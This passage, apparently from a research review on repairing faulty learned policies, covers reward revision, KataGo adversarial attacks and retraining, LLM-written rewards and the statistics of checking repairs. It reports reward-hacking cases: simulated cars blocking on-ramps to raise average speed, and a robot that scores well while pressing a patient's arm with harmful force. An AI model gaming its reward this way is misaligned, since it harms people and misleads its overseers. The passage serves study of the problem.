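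The percentages in the table are shares of detected attacks, not of patches. If companies had repaired 1,000 flaws well and 17 badly, and attackers had exploited those 17 along with 24 new flaws, the result would still be 17 out of 41. Attackers also have good reason to look near known flaws, since a patch gives them a starting point, and some of the 2020 attacks needed a change of only a line or two. This is another deliberate search for failures, so it can't provide a rate. A motorway car with a narrow fix would usually meet the next slow van by chance, because ordinary drivers aren't searching for gaps in the repair.

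The counts are also several years old, although attackers still find many flaws to exploit. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with a record 100 in 2023.

Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw comprehensively. A company whose users are under attack may reasonably block the known route first, but the full fix may then come late or never. In June 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw in the part of Windows that lets older programs print, but the patch only changed how an attacker would have to trigger it. Project Zero reported this in September, with a working demonstration, and Microsoft released a more complete patch the following January.

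## What designers repair when shown a policy's failures

Designers often repair a learned policy by revising its reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe the usual routine in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A designer writes a reward function, trains an agent with it and watches what the agent does. The designer then edits the reward function to remove whatever encouraged the unwanted behaviour, and trains again.

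In one example, a designer who wants traffic to flow smoothly rewards cars for a high average speed, and the cars learn to block the motorway's on-ramps. A penalty for blocking on-ramps would fix that failure. But average speed would still be the goal, so the cars might find another way to keep slower vehicles off the road.

### What a revised reward is evidence of

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, turn this routine into a mathematical model. The designer starts with a few environments, such as particular road layouts with particular traffic, and finds a reward that produces good driving in all of them. Later the designer comes across an environment where the reward produces bad driving, adds it to the set and revises the reward to suit the larger set. The model gives the probability that the designer will choose a particular reward at any stage:

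P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp( β × [R*(ξ₁) + R*(ξ₂) + … + R*(ξₙ)] )

- w is the reward the designer writes down, as a list of weights. One weight might set how much speed counts, and another how much a collision counts.
- w* is the list of weights that would produce the driving the designer wants everywhere. Nobody has this list.
- M is the set of n environments the designer has considered so far.
- ξ₁ is the drive the car would make in the first of those environments if it earned as much of the written reward w as possible. ξ₂ is its drive in the second, and so on.
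- R* is the score each drive would get under w*, which means how good it is by the designer's real standards.
- β is how reliably the designer picks good rewards. At zero, every reward is equally likely. At a very high value, the designer almost always picks the best.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the total for all possible rewards gives probabilities.

In the formula, a designer is more likely to choose a reward the better the resulting behaviour does in the environments seen so far. The formula doesn't include unseen environments.

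The motorway car brakes too late and hits a slow lorry at a junction. Its designer could choose among three rewards: the original, one with an added penalty for speeding near that junction, and one with an added penalty for leaving too short a gap for the difference in speed. A safe drive is worth 10 to the designer, a crash is worth 0, and β is 0.5. These numbers are invented.

| | Original reward | Junction penalty | Gap penalty |
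|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the drive on an empty road | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the drive behind the lorry at the junction | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of choosing this reward after seeing those two | 0.3% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Value of the drive behind a slow van on the open road | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Chance of choosing this reward after seeing all three | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

After two environments, the original reward totals 10, and exp(0.5 × 10) is about 148. The other two rewards each total 20, which gives about 22,000. They tie because they produce equally good drives in everything the designer has seen, and only the van distinguishes them.

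He and Dragan also use the formula in reverse, starting from the reward the designer wrote and inferring what the designer probably wants. Suppose the designer wrote the junction penalty. According to the model, a designer who cares about every crash and one who cares only about crashes at the junction are equally likely to write it, because they would give the same scores to the two drives they have seen. The revised reward is therefore evidence about what the designer wants on an empty road and at the junction. It is no evidence about how much the designer cares about tailgating a van on the open road, although taken literally it suggests that the designer worries about this less than about speeding at the junction.

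The formula, which He and Dragan took from earlier work, assumes that designers judge rewards only by their results. It is not a measurement of how people choose. A designer who had worked out that the car brakes too late might prefer the gap penalty without ever seeing the van, and the formula does not account for that kind of understanding.

### Which failures to show a designer

He and Dragan used the model to build a system that suggests which environment the designer should look at next. The system keeps many guesses about w*, weighted by how well each one explains the rewards the designer has written so far. It then picks the environment where the designer's next revision should narrow down the guesses most. On the motorway, it would likely propose the slow van rather than another empty road, because the guesses imply different driving around the van.

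The system was tested on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. In simulations with an artificial designer, the environments it proposed led to better rewards than random environments or the most crowded ones. One useful proposal was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the car crashed. Crowded roads tended to be repetitive and often caused no failure despite looking harder, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with crowding.

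Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution then tried the task. They had ten minutes to learn what the parts of the reward meant, then designed rewards over four rounds. Each expert used all three ways of choosing the next environment, in varying order. Since nobody knew the experts' true preferences, He and Dragan counted how often the resulting drives in separate test environments broke any of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The environments the system proposed led to the fewest violations on average. He and Dragan present the counts in a chart and don't discuss the size of the difference.

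Designers without the system still received a new environment in every round, either a random one or a crowded one. The experiment therefore supports choosing cases carefully, but it can't show whether designers do better with concrete cases than with, say, a table of crash rates.

The violation counts also leave out some bad driving. Tailgating broke none of the seven rules, and neither did some near misses that the experts rated among the worst drives. He and Dragan argue that a search aimed only at rule violations would miss such cases. Their own search can only propose environments from a collection prepared beforehand, so if real roads differ drastically from that collection, the car may still fail in ways the designer never saw.

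### Thirty people and a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people revise rewards without such help. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards this way.

The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent became hungry again unless it kept eating, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. At each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal was for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. They had an hour to train as many agents as they liked.

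Sixteen of the 30 (53 per cent) submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, an agent that maximised the reward would not stay fed as well as it could. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward function gave 0.5 per step for being only hungry and 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. An agent that stays beside the water collects 0.5 per step without ever eating. If it goes to eat, it can earn 1 per step, but only until it becomes thirsty and has to walk back for almost no reward. The trip is therefore worthwhile only if the food is close. The participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being only hungry was "not the way to go", because the agent would wait at the water instead of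 looking for food, but the final version still included that reward.

This looks much like He and Dragan's model, in which a reward suits the environments its designer has seen. The program placed the food and water at random for each new agent. If all placements were equally likely, two-thirds would have been in neighbouring corners, the easy layout, so a participant who tested a final reward only once would probably have seen it there. But Booth and colleagues did not report which layouts each person had seen, so their results can't confirm this explanation. They attributed most of the mistakes to how participants chose the reward values. To set them, 83 per cent of participants ranked how good each condition was, and only 30 per cent remarked that rewards add up over time.

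Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted their rewards to their algorithm or settings. The 22 exclude people who tried only one reward or whose final reward was invalid even in the easiest layout. A final reward counted as overfitted if one of the person's other rewards did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, then submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The test is fairly easy to fail, because anyone who tried many rewards had many chances to discard a better one.

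This is overfitting to a training set-up rather than to a failure example, so it only indirectly supports the worry about narrow repairs. It shows that people who revise a reward until it works may end up with one that works only under the conditions they used. About half the participants mentioned a specific error before changing their reward, but Booth and colleagues didn't check whether those revisions were narrower than the others.

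Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A developer who fixes late braking with a new reward function and later changes the training settings therefore can't assume that the fix will still work.

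The participants were called "experts", but seven were undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Professionals with more than an hour might do better, though driving on a motorway is also a much harder task than navigating a grid with four rewards.

### One environment at a time

Designers often find that changing the reward to fix behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. To avoid this, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a method in which the designer writes a reward for each environment independently and a program then works out a common reward from them.

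The program uses essentially the same formula as He and Dragan's model, applied to one environment at a time. For the motorway car, the designer might write one reward that works at the junction, another that works behind the van and a third that works in a traffic jam. The program would then search for weights under which all three resulting drives score well.

Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with the usual method of writing one reward for all of them. Thirty online workers designed rewards for a grid with different kinds of terrain, and 60 designed rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods. On average, separate design took 51 per cent less time. It also reduced regret, which is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible, by 70 per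 cent in environments the workers had not seen.

People did better when they dealt with one case at a time, but this doesn't remove the worry about narrow repairs, because a program did the generalising for them. It treated each reward as evidence about the environment it was written for. A designer who wrote a reward for the latest crash and then used it everywhere would not have that help.

Ratner and colleagues also ran the single reward from the usual method through a similar program, and separate design still did better, so the program alone doesn't explain the improvement.

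In further experiments on the grid, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. The two methods did about equally well when each environment had only two kinds, and also when each had all five, which made it almost as complicated as the whole problem. Separate design clearly saved time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although it led to lower regret in all four cases.

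In the same experiments, people took longer to design rewards in environments where very few rewards lead to the right behaviour than in those where many do, but their final rewards then worked better in other environments. The lorry at the junction is an easy case, because penalising either speeding or short gaps there prevents the crash. A failure that few changes to the reward would fix gives the designer more information about what the reward should be, so it may be a better one to study.

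Ratner and colleagues made the task simpler than real debugging. Participants saw the path the robot should take and moved sliders until the robot followed it. They didn't have to notice a failure, explain it or decide what good behaviour would look like.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to avoid breaking the parts of a reward that already work. Their method keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction to it:

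repaired reward = designer's reward + correction

People compare runs by the current policy with runs by a reference policy, such as one already in use, and judge which run in each pair is better. The method uses these judgements to learn a correction to the designer's reward. Training pushes the correction towards zero where the reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, training favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one. On a set of benchmark tasks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The result still depends on which runs people compare, because a reward can rank every pair correctly and still be wrong about a situation that appears in none of them.

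### Patches for a Super Mario player

Other repairs change the policy in selected situations without changing the reward. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) let people make such repairs to an agent that plays a copy of the video game Super Mario Bros. The agent had learned on the game's original first level, and the researchers built a new level that made it fail in three places. It ran into enemies when there were coins above it, hit a platform overhead and died when it tried to jump on an enemy, and jumped in circles endlessly near a trapped enemy.

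Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning watched the agent play. They could pause the game, go back to the moment before a mistake and ask why the agent had chosen its action or why it hadn't chosen another. To make a repair, they picked the features of the situation that mattered, a better action and a goal, such as killing the enemy. The program trained the agent for five to 30 seconds in a small practice area that matched the description. It then applied what the agent had learned to every situation with the same features.

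Twelve of the 13 got the agent through the level, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. The researchers also tried to fix the faults by changing the reward and training eight new agents, which took between three and seven hours. Two of these agents overcame none of the faults, and the other six overcame all but the one with the coins. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi think that, in the coin case, the agent had learned a wrong model of what its actions would lead to. If so, a designer who responds to every failure by editing the reward could make many edits without fixing that fault.

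The repairs were plausible, since they removed the failures people had seen, but we can't tell from the study how many were correct. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi don't report testing the repaired agents on another level. They also don't say whether the agents could still finish the original level, which would have been an easy check for new faults. In DBGBench, where programmers repaired ordinary software, the most common kind of error was breaking something else.

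The features a person picked determined where each patch applied. A patch based only on the distance to the enemy would change the agent's behaviour wherever an enemy was that far away, including places where it had been playing well. Adding the nearby platforms and coins might limit the change to just one spot. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with conflicting goals for similar situations can produce unwanted behaviour, and suggest letting users choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only in one place.

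All the participants had the agent's explanations, so the study doesn't show what they would have repaired from the recording alone. They also had a natural stopping point, because the task was to finish one level. People revising a chatbot's prompt similarly tended to stop after a new instruction had worked once.

### Retraining Go programs on their defeats

A developer can also train the policy on its failures. The most thorough test of this comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo normally plays far better than people, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an attacking program that beat it in 97 per cent of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

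The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. People can learn this trick too, and one of the researchers used it without a computer's help to beat several of the best Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding failure examples to its training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from handwritten positions based on the attack. The developer later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent.

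*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The original attacker never beat the retrained KataGo. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against the new version, it won up to 92 per cent of games with only a slight variation on its old strategy. The further training took only 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence.

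The next defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained to beat the improved KataGo. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type was causing the vulnerability.

The table shows how often new attackers won. Search steps measure how much KataGo looks ahead before each move, and with 64 steps it plays better than any human.

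| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
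| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences withstood variants of the attacks, although the nine rounds made the program harder to beat when it could search further ahead. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks in February 2024, but the researchers still trained another attacker that beat the May version in more than half of its games.

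Retraining KataGo on the known positions was a plausible repair, but it left most of the fault in place. To a person, the new rings are the same trick with small changes in size or in the stones inside, and anyone who can defend against one can defend against the rest. KataGo apparently learned about particular rings rather than rings in general. One likely reason is that rings are rare in self-play, so the program has many separate weaknesses against them, and each attacker exploits whichever it finds first. The "gift" attack has nothing to do with rings, so someone who looked only for variants of the original failure would not have found it.

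These win rates are a poor guide to ordinary games, because each attacker had trained to beat one program. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the program completely. The motorway car faces no attacker, so it might benefit more from retraining on its crashes than these results suggest. But traffic varies too, and if the car learns about particular lorries as KataGo learned about particular rings, it could still fail when it meets a van.

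*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines transformer layers with a more traditional design and greatly reduces the ring attacker's success rate from about 70 per cent. Resisting this known attack is easier than resisting an attacker trained against the new network, and KataGo's retrained versions had also resisted it.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern outside policies, in a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. After the network was retrained on the attacks that had fooled it, the original attacker's success rate fell from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, and successful attacks on the network's main weak point fell by 96 per cent. A new attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most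 of its successes.

### When an AI system makes the repair

Language models can now carry out the whole loop of revising a reward, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents a benchmark for such methods. The model writes several reward functions in code, the program trains a policy with each, and the model uses the results to write better ones. In one round for a robot that had to press a button, eight rewards produced policies with success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent.

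More rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. The researchers think this is because the later revisions mostly adjusted the weights in a formula and seldom changed its structure. For the motorway car, this would mean repeatedly rebalancing speed against collisions without adding a term for the gap to the vehicle in front.

The loop can also miss failures that don't affect the score. One simulated robot did well on the benchmark's measure of scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies earned more than three-quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Those judgments are subjective and came from only two raters, who had both helped write the paper, but the force on the patient's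 arm doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. A person watching the video might also have missed it, because force is hard to see.

In a study of a different kind of repair, an overall measure of agreement with a good policy was misleading. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) asked a language-model agent to repair a policy that sets hotel prices in a simulator. The policy is a table that gives a price for each combination of time, rooms sold and market conditions. The agent could see how the policy's prices differed from an approved policy's in 12 broad types of situation, for example that it charged low prices too often. It couldn't see the approved price for any particular case, or how much revenue either policy earned.

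Zhu and Chang compared the agent with simpler programs and tested every repaired policy on 5,000 new episodes. They measured agreement with the approved policy using two distances. The overall distance compares the mix of prices across all episodes, and the other compares the mix within each episode and averages the results. Both range from 0 for identical mixes to 2 for mixes with no prices in common.

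| Who made the repair | Revenue per available room | Overall distance | Distance within episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting policy) | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| AI agent | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 |
| Direct conversion of the feedback into prices | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 |
| Search program | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 |
| Search program guided by the feedback, with more attempts | 99.70 | 0.074 | 0.746 |
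| Approved policy | 108.75 | 0 | 0 |

Both search programs left the hotel earning less than it had with no repair, although their repairs scored best on the overall distance. A policy can do well on that measure by charging high and low prices in the right proportions, even if it charges them at the wrong times. The distance within episodes was a better guide here, but it is also only a summary, and it still ranks both search programs well ahead of the starting policy, which earned more.

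The AI agent did well, but simply converting the feedback into prices earned almost as much. The agent's main advantage was that its prices within each episode were closer to the approved policy's.

Zhu and Chang also gave the agent feedback with the labels mixed up, so that a real error in one type of situation appeared under another. Revenue fell to 94.30, well below that of the starting policy. The agent had only 200 attempts in this test, compared with 2,500 in the main one, but the mislabeling probably caused the drop, because with correct labels the agent earned 105.50 after only 100 attempts.

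None of the editors were human, and they worked from statistical summaries instead of recorded failures. The results also come from one simulator and a single main run, so they are better evidence about how to judge a repair than about what a human designer would have changed.

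## Ways of showing failures and checking repairs

A recording of a failure doesn't show where the failures stop, what other failures exist or how often the policy succeeds. Researchers have tried giving people each kind of missing information, mostly for image classifiers and question-answering systems, which don't act over time as a policy does. Some of it helped, but several additions made no measurable difference.

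### A failure beside a near-identical success

The motorway car starts to brake at 8 metres. Behind a lorry doing 20 metres per second it needs 10 metres, so it crashes. Behind a lorry doing 22 it needs only 8² ÷ (2 × 5) = 6.4 metres, so it slows down in time. The clips of these two cases differ only in the lorry's speed. Seeing the car get through the same junction safely in the second clip counts against the idea that it can't cope with the junction, and draws a developer's attention to the difference in speed.

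The pair doesn't show whether the junction also matters. To find out, the developer needs a second crash with the original speeds on the open road. Traffic is partly random, so repeating both runs would also help check whether the difference was luck.

*AdaT²* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversational agents that serve airline, retail, telecom and banking customers. It generates tests for both sides of an explicit boundary, such as the last day a customer can return a purchase.

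Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested contrasting cases with people. They found only a few small areas where a real question-answering model tended to fail, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. In the study, 150 online workers answered questions about short passages and could press a button to let the AI answer instead.

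A hundred of the workers first practised on nine questions, seeing the right answer and the AI's answer after each. Half of these workers then saw two similar cases, one where they should rely on the AI and one where they shouldn't, along with ten words typical of the topic. The other half saw the words that most influenced the AI, highlighted by a method called LIME, and later viewed nine more examples. Both groups wrote down a lesson from each practice question. The remaining 50 workers had no practice.

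| | Contrasting cases | Highlighted words | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | not applicable |
| Overall score, out of 100 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when they answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when they let the AI answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

More people drew the right lessons when they saw contrasting cases along with the list of typical words, but half still drew the wrong ones. Some lessons were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good only at questions about musicians. Because people saw the cases and the list together, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

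Overall, workers who were taught scored hardly better than those who were not. The comparison is a little unfair because the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Among workers who saw contrasting cases, those who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 and the others scored 53.5, but careful workers may be better at both drawing lessons and the scored task.

### Several failures, and the successes around them

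One clip usually shows one fault. If a fault causes a share s of all crashes, the chance that k randomly drawn crashes include at least one example of it is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

In the invented breakdown used earlier, lane changes caused 19 per cent of the motorway car's crashes. A developer who looks at one crash picked at random has a 19 per cent chance of seeing that fault. That chance rises to 65 per cent with five crashes and 88 per cent with ten.

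Showing several failures therefore makes a developer more likely to see a second fault, but it is less clear that it helps people reason better. In the Frogger study, clips of common and rare situations worked well together, but a summary with six types of moment did badly. People who looked at whole groups of image-recognition errors also often guessed the wrong pattern.

In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten published analyses of language systems' errors. Each analysis covered 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5 per cent of the total, and Wu and colleagues warn that such samples are probably unrepresentative. Whether they are representative depends on how the analysts drew them. A random sample of 85 errors, about the average size, is enough to estimate how common a fault is among the errors to within about 11 percentage points, however many errors there are.

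Vague descriptions may be a bigger problem. The researchers asked ten experts to read a published description of one type of error, "imprecise answer boundaries", and write a search query that would find every example. On average, the experts rated their confidence that their queries matched the description at 4.8 out of 5. But the share of the system's errors that each query picked out ranged from 13.8 to 45.2 per cent.

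Leaving out successes can also mislead experts. Four of the ten suspected that the system was easily distracted by names of the same kind as the right answer. For instance, when asked who created a piece of music, it might name another musician in the passage. The researchers found 192 errors that seemed to support a general version of this idea, but the system gave exactly the right answer more often when the passage contained such a distraction (79 per cent) than it did overall (68 per cent). Participants who had believed the idea rejected or revised it after making similar comparisons.

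The researchers then replaced the distracting name in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. The system answered 91 of the questions correctly after the change, so the distraction had contributed to many of these errors, even though passages with distractions weren't harder on average. When a failure has no near-identical success to compare it with, an edit like this can create one.

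All ten experts used the Errudite tool, so the study can't show how much worse their conclusions would have been without it.

### Adding a failure rate and a description

A developer could attach a label to each crash clip that describes the situations where similar crashes occur and how often the car fails in them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures of whether such a description is worth teaching:

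coverage = failures that fit the description ÷ all failures

error ratio = failures that fit the description ÷ successes that fit it

Suppose the motorway car came up behind a much slower vehicle in 240 of its 1,000 runs and hit it in 200 of them. "Approaching a much slower vehicle" then covers 200 of the 247 crashes, or 81 per cent, with an error ratio of 200 ÷ 40 = 5. "Driving in traffic" covers every crash but gives the developer almost no information, because it also covers the 753 runs without a crash, so its error ratio is only 247 ÷ 753 = 0.33.

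*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested labels of this kind on 225 people. They had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw a note whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI was weak, such as "the AI is 20 per cent accurate on items of this type". The researchers simulated the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten in the weak groups.

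People who saw the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone when judging reviews and birds, but not satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answer in any of the three tasks. The notes helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. The AI's answers made people worse at telling these apart than they were on their own, and the notes prevented this.

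In the fake-review task, the notes did not significantly change people's accuracy on the reviews they described. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a note appeared would have been right on seven out of ten of those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Similarly, a developer may know exactly where a policy fails without knowing what to change.

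*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested fuller lessons, which helped in one task but not another. People tried a case and learned whether they and the AI had got it right. They then read a description of the group of cases it came from, saw how accurate people and the AI were on that group, and could browse more examples.

People looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the AI's help. Those who had taken these lessons were right 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.2 per cent for those who had not. Another group, which practised with feedback but saw no descriptions, was right 80.4 per cent of the time. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of practice could be due to chance, and a different algorithm chose the cases for the group without descriptions, so it is uncertain whether the descriptions themselves helped.

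On exam questions, the lessons had no effect (people scored 74.4 per cent with them and 75.0 without). People who got only a recommendation about when to use the AI scored 69.8 per cent and took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in score was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lessons had failed on exam questions. One likely reason is that the descriptions were poor. When they tested the program that wrote the descriptions on known weak spots of several language models, its average score for matching the right descriptions was never above 3.25 out of 5. The measure of success may also have been wrong, because someone can correctly realise that the AI will get a question wrong and still not know the answer.

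They therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied the descriptions from the earlier experiment and answered again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail. But the participants saw the same questions both times, and no group answered twice without studying the descriptions, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

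The average also hid large losses in some subjects. Accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent for machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't clearly fit. A label meant to prevent overgeneralising can therefore cause it, especially if readers have to decide which cases the label covers.

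### Tests organised by capability

Adding information to a failure does little for a developer who never looks for other faults. CheckList, the method introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), starts from a list of things a language system should be able to do, such as understand negation or cope with typing errors. Testers then write three types of test for each ability, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. The same types would suit the motorway car:

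- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases to check one behaviour, such as stopping behind a stationary queue.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the result. A mirror image of the road should produce a mirror image of the driving.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should affect the result in a known way. If the lorry is slower, the car should brake sooner.

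In the user study, 18 people with experience of language technology spent two hours testing a system that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six had no guidance, six had the list of abilities, and six had both the list and templates for generating many similar cases. Participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | No guidance | List | List and templates |
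|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list seems to account for most of the difference. People without it tested little beyond vocabulary, synonyms and typing errors. The testers themselves judged which bugs were worth fixing, but someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

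This is good evidence that a list widens the search, although the groups were small. Nobody started from a known failure, so the study doesn't show whether a list would help someone already preoccupied with one bug. People without the templates also often tested the right ability but missed its bugs because their test cases were too alike. Testing the car behind ten lorries at the same speed would have the same weakness.

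CheckList also helped a Microsoft team whose commercial system had been through many rounds of testing and repair. In about five hours, the team wrote roughly 20 working tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about. The team already had a benchmark for negation, but CheckList let it test negation more thoroughly.

AdaTest, a later tool, uses a language model to suggest new test cases similar to those that have come closest to making the system fail. A person decides which suggestions are valid and what the right answer is. Its developers asked ten experts to find failures in two language systems, with eight minutes for each task. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, though several of those failures may come from one fault.

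### Checking a repair

The first check is to rerun the recorded case. This is quick and catches repairs that don't work at all, but a driving policy that never moves the car would also pass.

The next check is to test the repaired policy on held-out variants, preferably chosen by someone other than the person who made the repair. The choice of variants depends on the diagnosis. For late braking, they would include the slow van, the traffic jam and the mirror-image lane. They should also include situations that were already safe, such as a lorry only slightly slower than the car, in case the repaired car now brakes unnecessarily.

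A run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. If the repaired policy fails with probability p each time, the chance of n independent runs with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the value of p for which that chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 30 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent (9.5 by the exact formula). Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean runs. A repaired car that still crashed in one run out of 20 would complete 30 runs without crashing about 21 per cent of the time.

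The rule assumes that the runs are independent and come from the conditions the developer cares about. If a simulator repeats the same traffic 30 times and the policy has no randomness, the developer has only one result. Thirty varied runs at the junction give an upper limit for the crash rate there, but they give no information about the crash rate on the open road.

Trying one repair after another until one passes also weakens the test. Suppose a developer tries ten repairs, each of which leaves the car crashing in 10 per cent of runs. Each repair has a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 runs without a crash, but the chance that at least one does is 35 per cent. The developer should therefore test the chosen repair again on fresh cases.

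The last check is whether the repair has damaged other parts of the policy's behaviour. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners described fixing one problem and then seeing the system fail in unrelated ways. Some practitioners in another study avoided or limited updates because they worried about causing such failures.

A repair can improve the overall score while making one kind of failure more common. In the invented split, the car had 200 late-braking crashes and 47 lane-change crashes in 1,000 runs. If a repair eliminated the late-braking crashes but raised lane-change crashes to 90, total crashes would fall from 247 to 90, and the repair would look like a success. The developer would need to count crashes by cause to notice the increase.

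Even then, the repair might not be responsible, because the old car's rear-end collisions may have ended some runs before a lane-change crash could happen. Running both versions from the same starting conditions helps distinguish the two explanations. If the old car completed a run safely and the new one crashes, the repair may have done harm, although some of these differences will be due to chance.

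AdaTest's developers found hidden damage of this kind in a system that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Further training on test cases from CheckList's templates barely changed its accuracy on ordinary questions, which fell from 91.9 to 91.0 per cent, but reduced its accuracy on a separate set of difficult questions from 44.4 to 32.9 per cent. Training on cases from several rounds of AdaTest raised accuracy on the difficult set to 53.8 per cent, with a similar small loss on ordinary questions. After each round of repair, a person used the tool to look for failures the repair had introduced and added them to the training cases. This repeated checking probably mattered, because cases from the first round alone also tended to cause new faults.

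### EvalXRL and repairs made by AI

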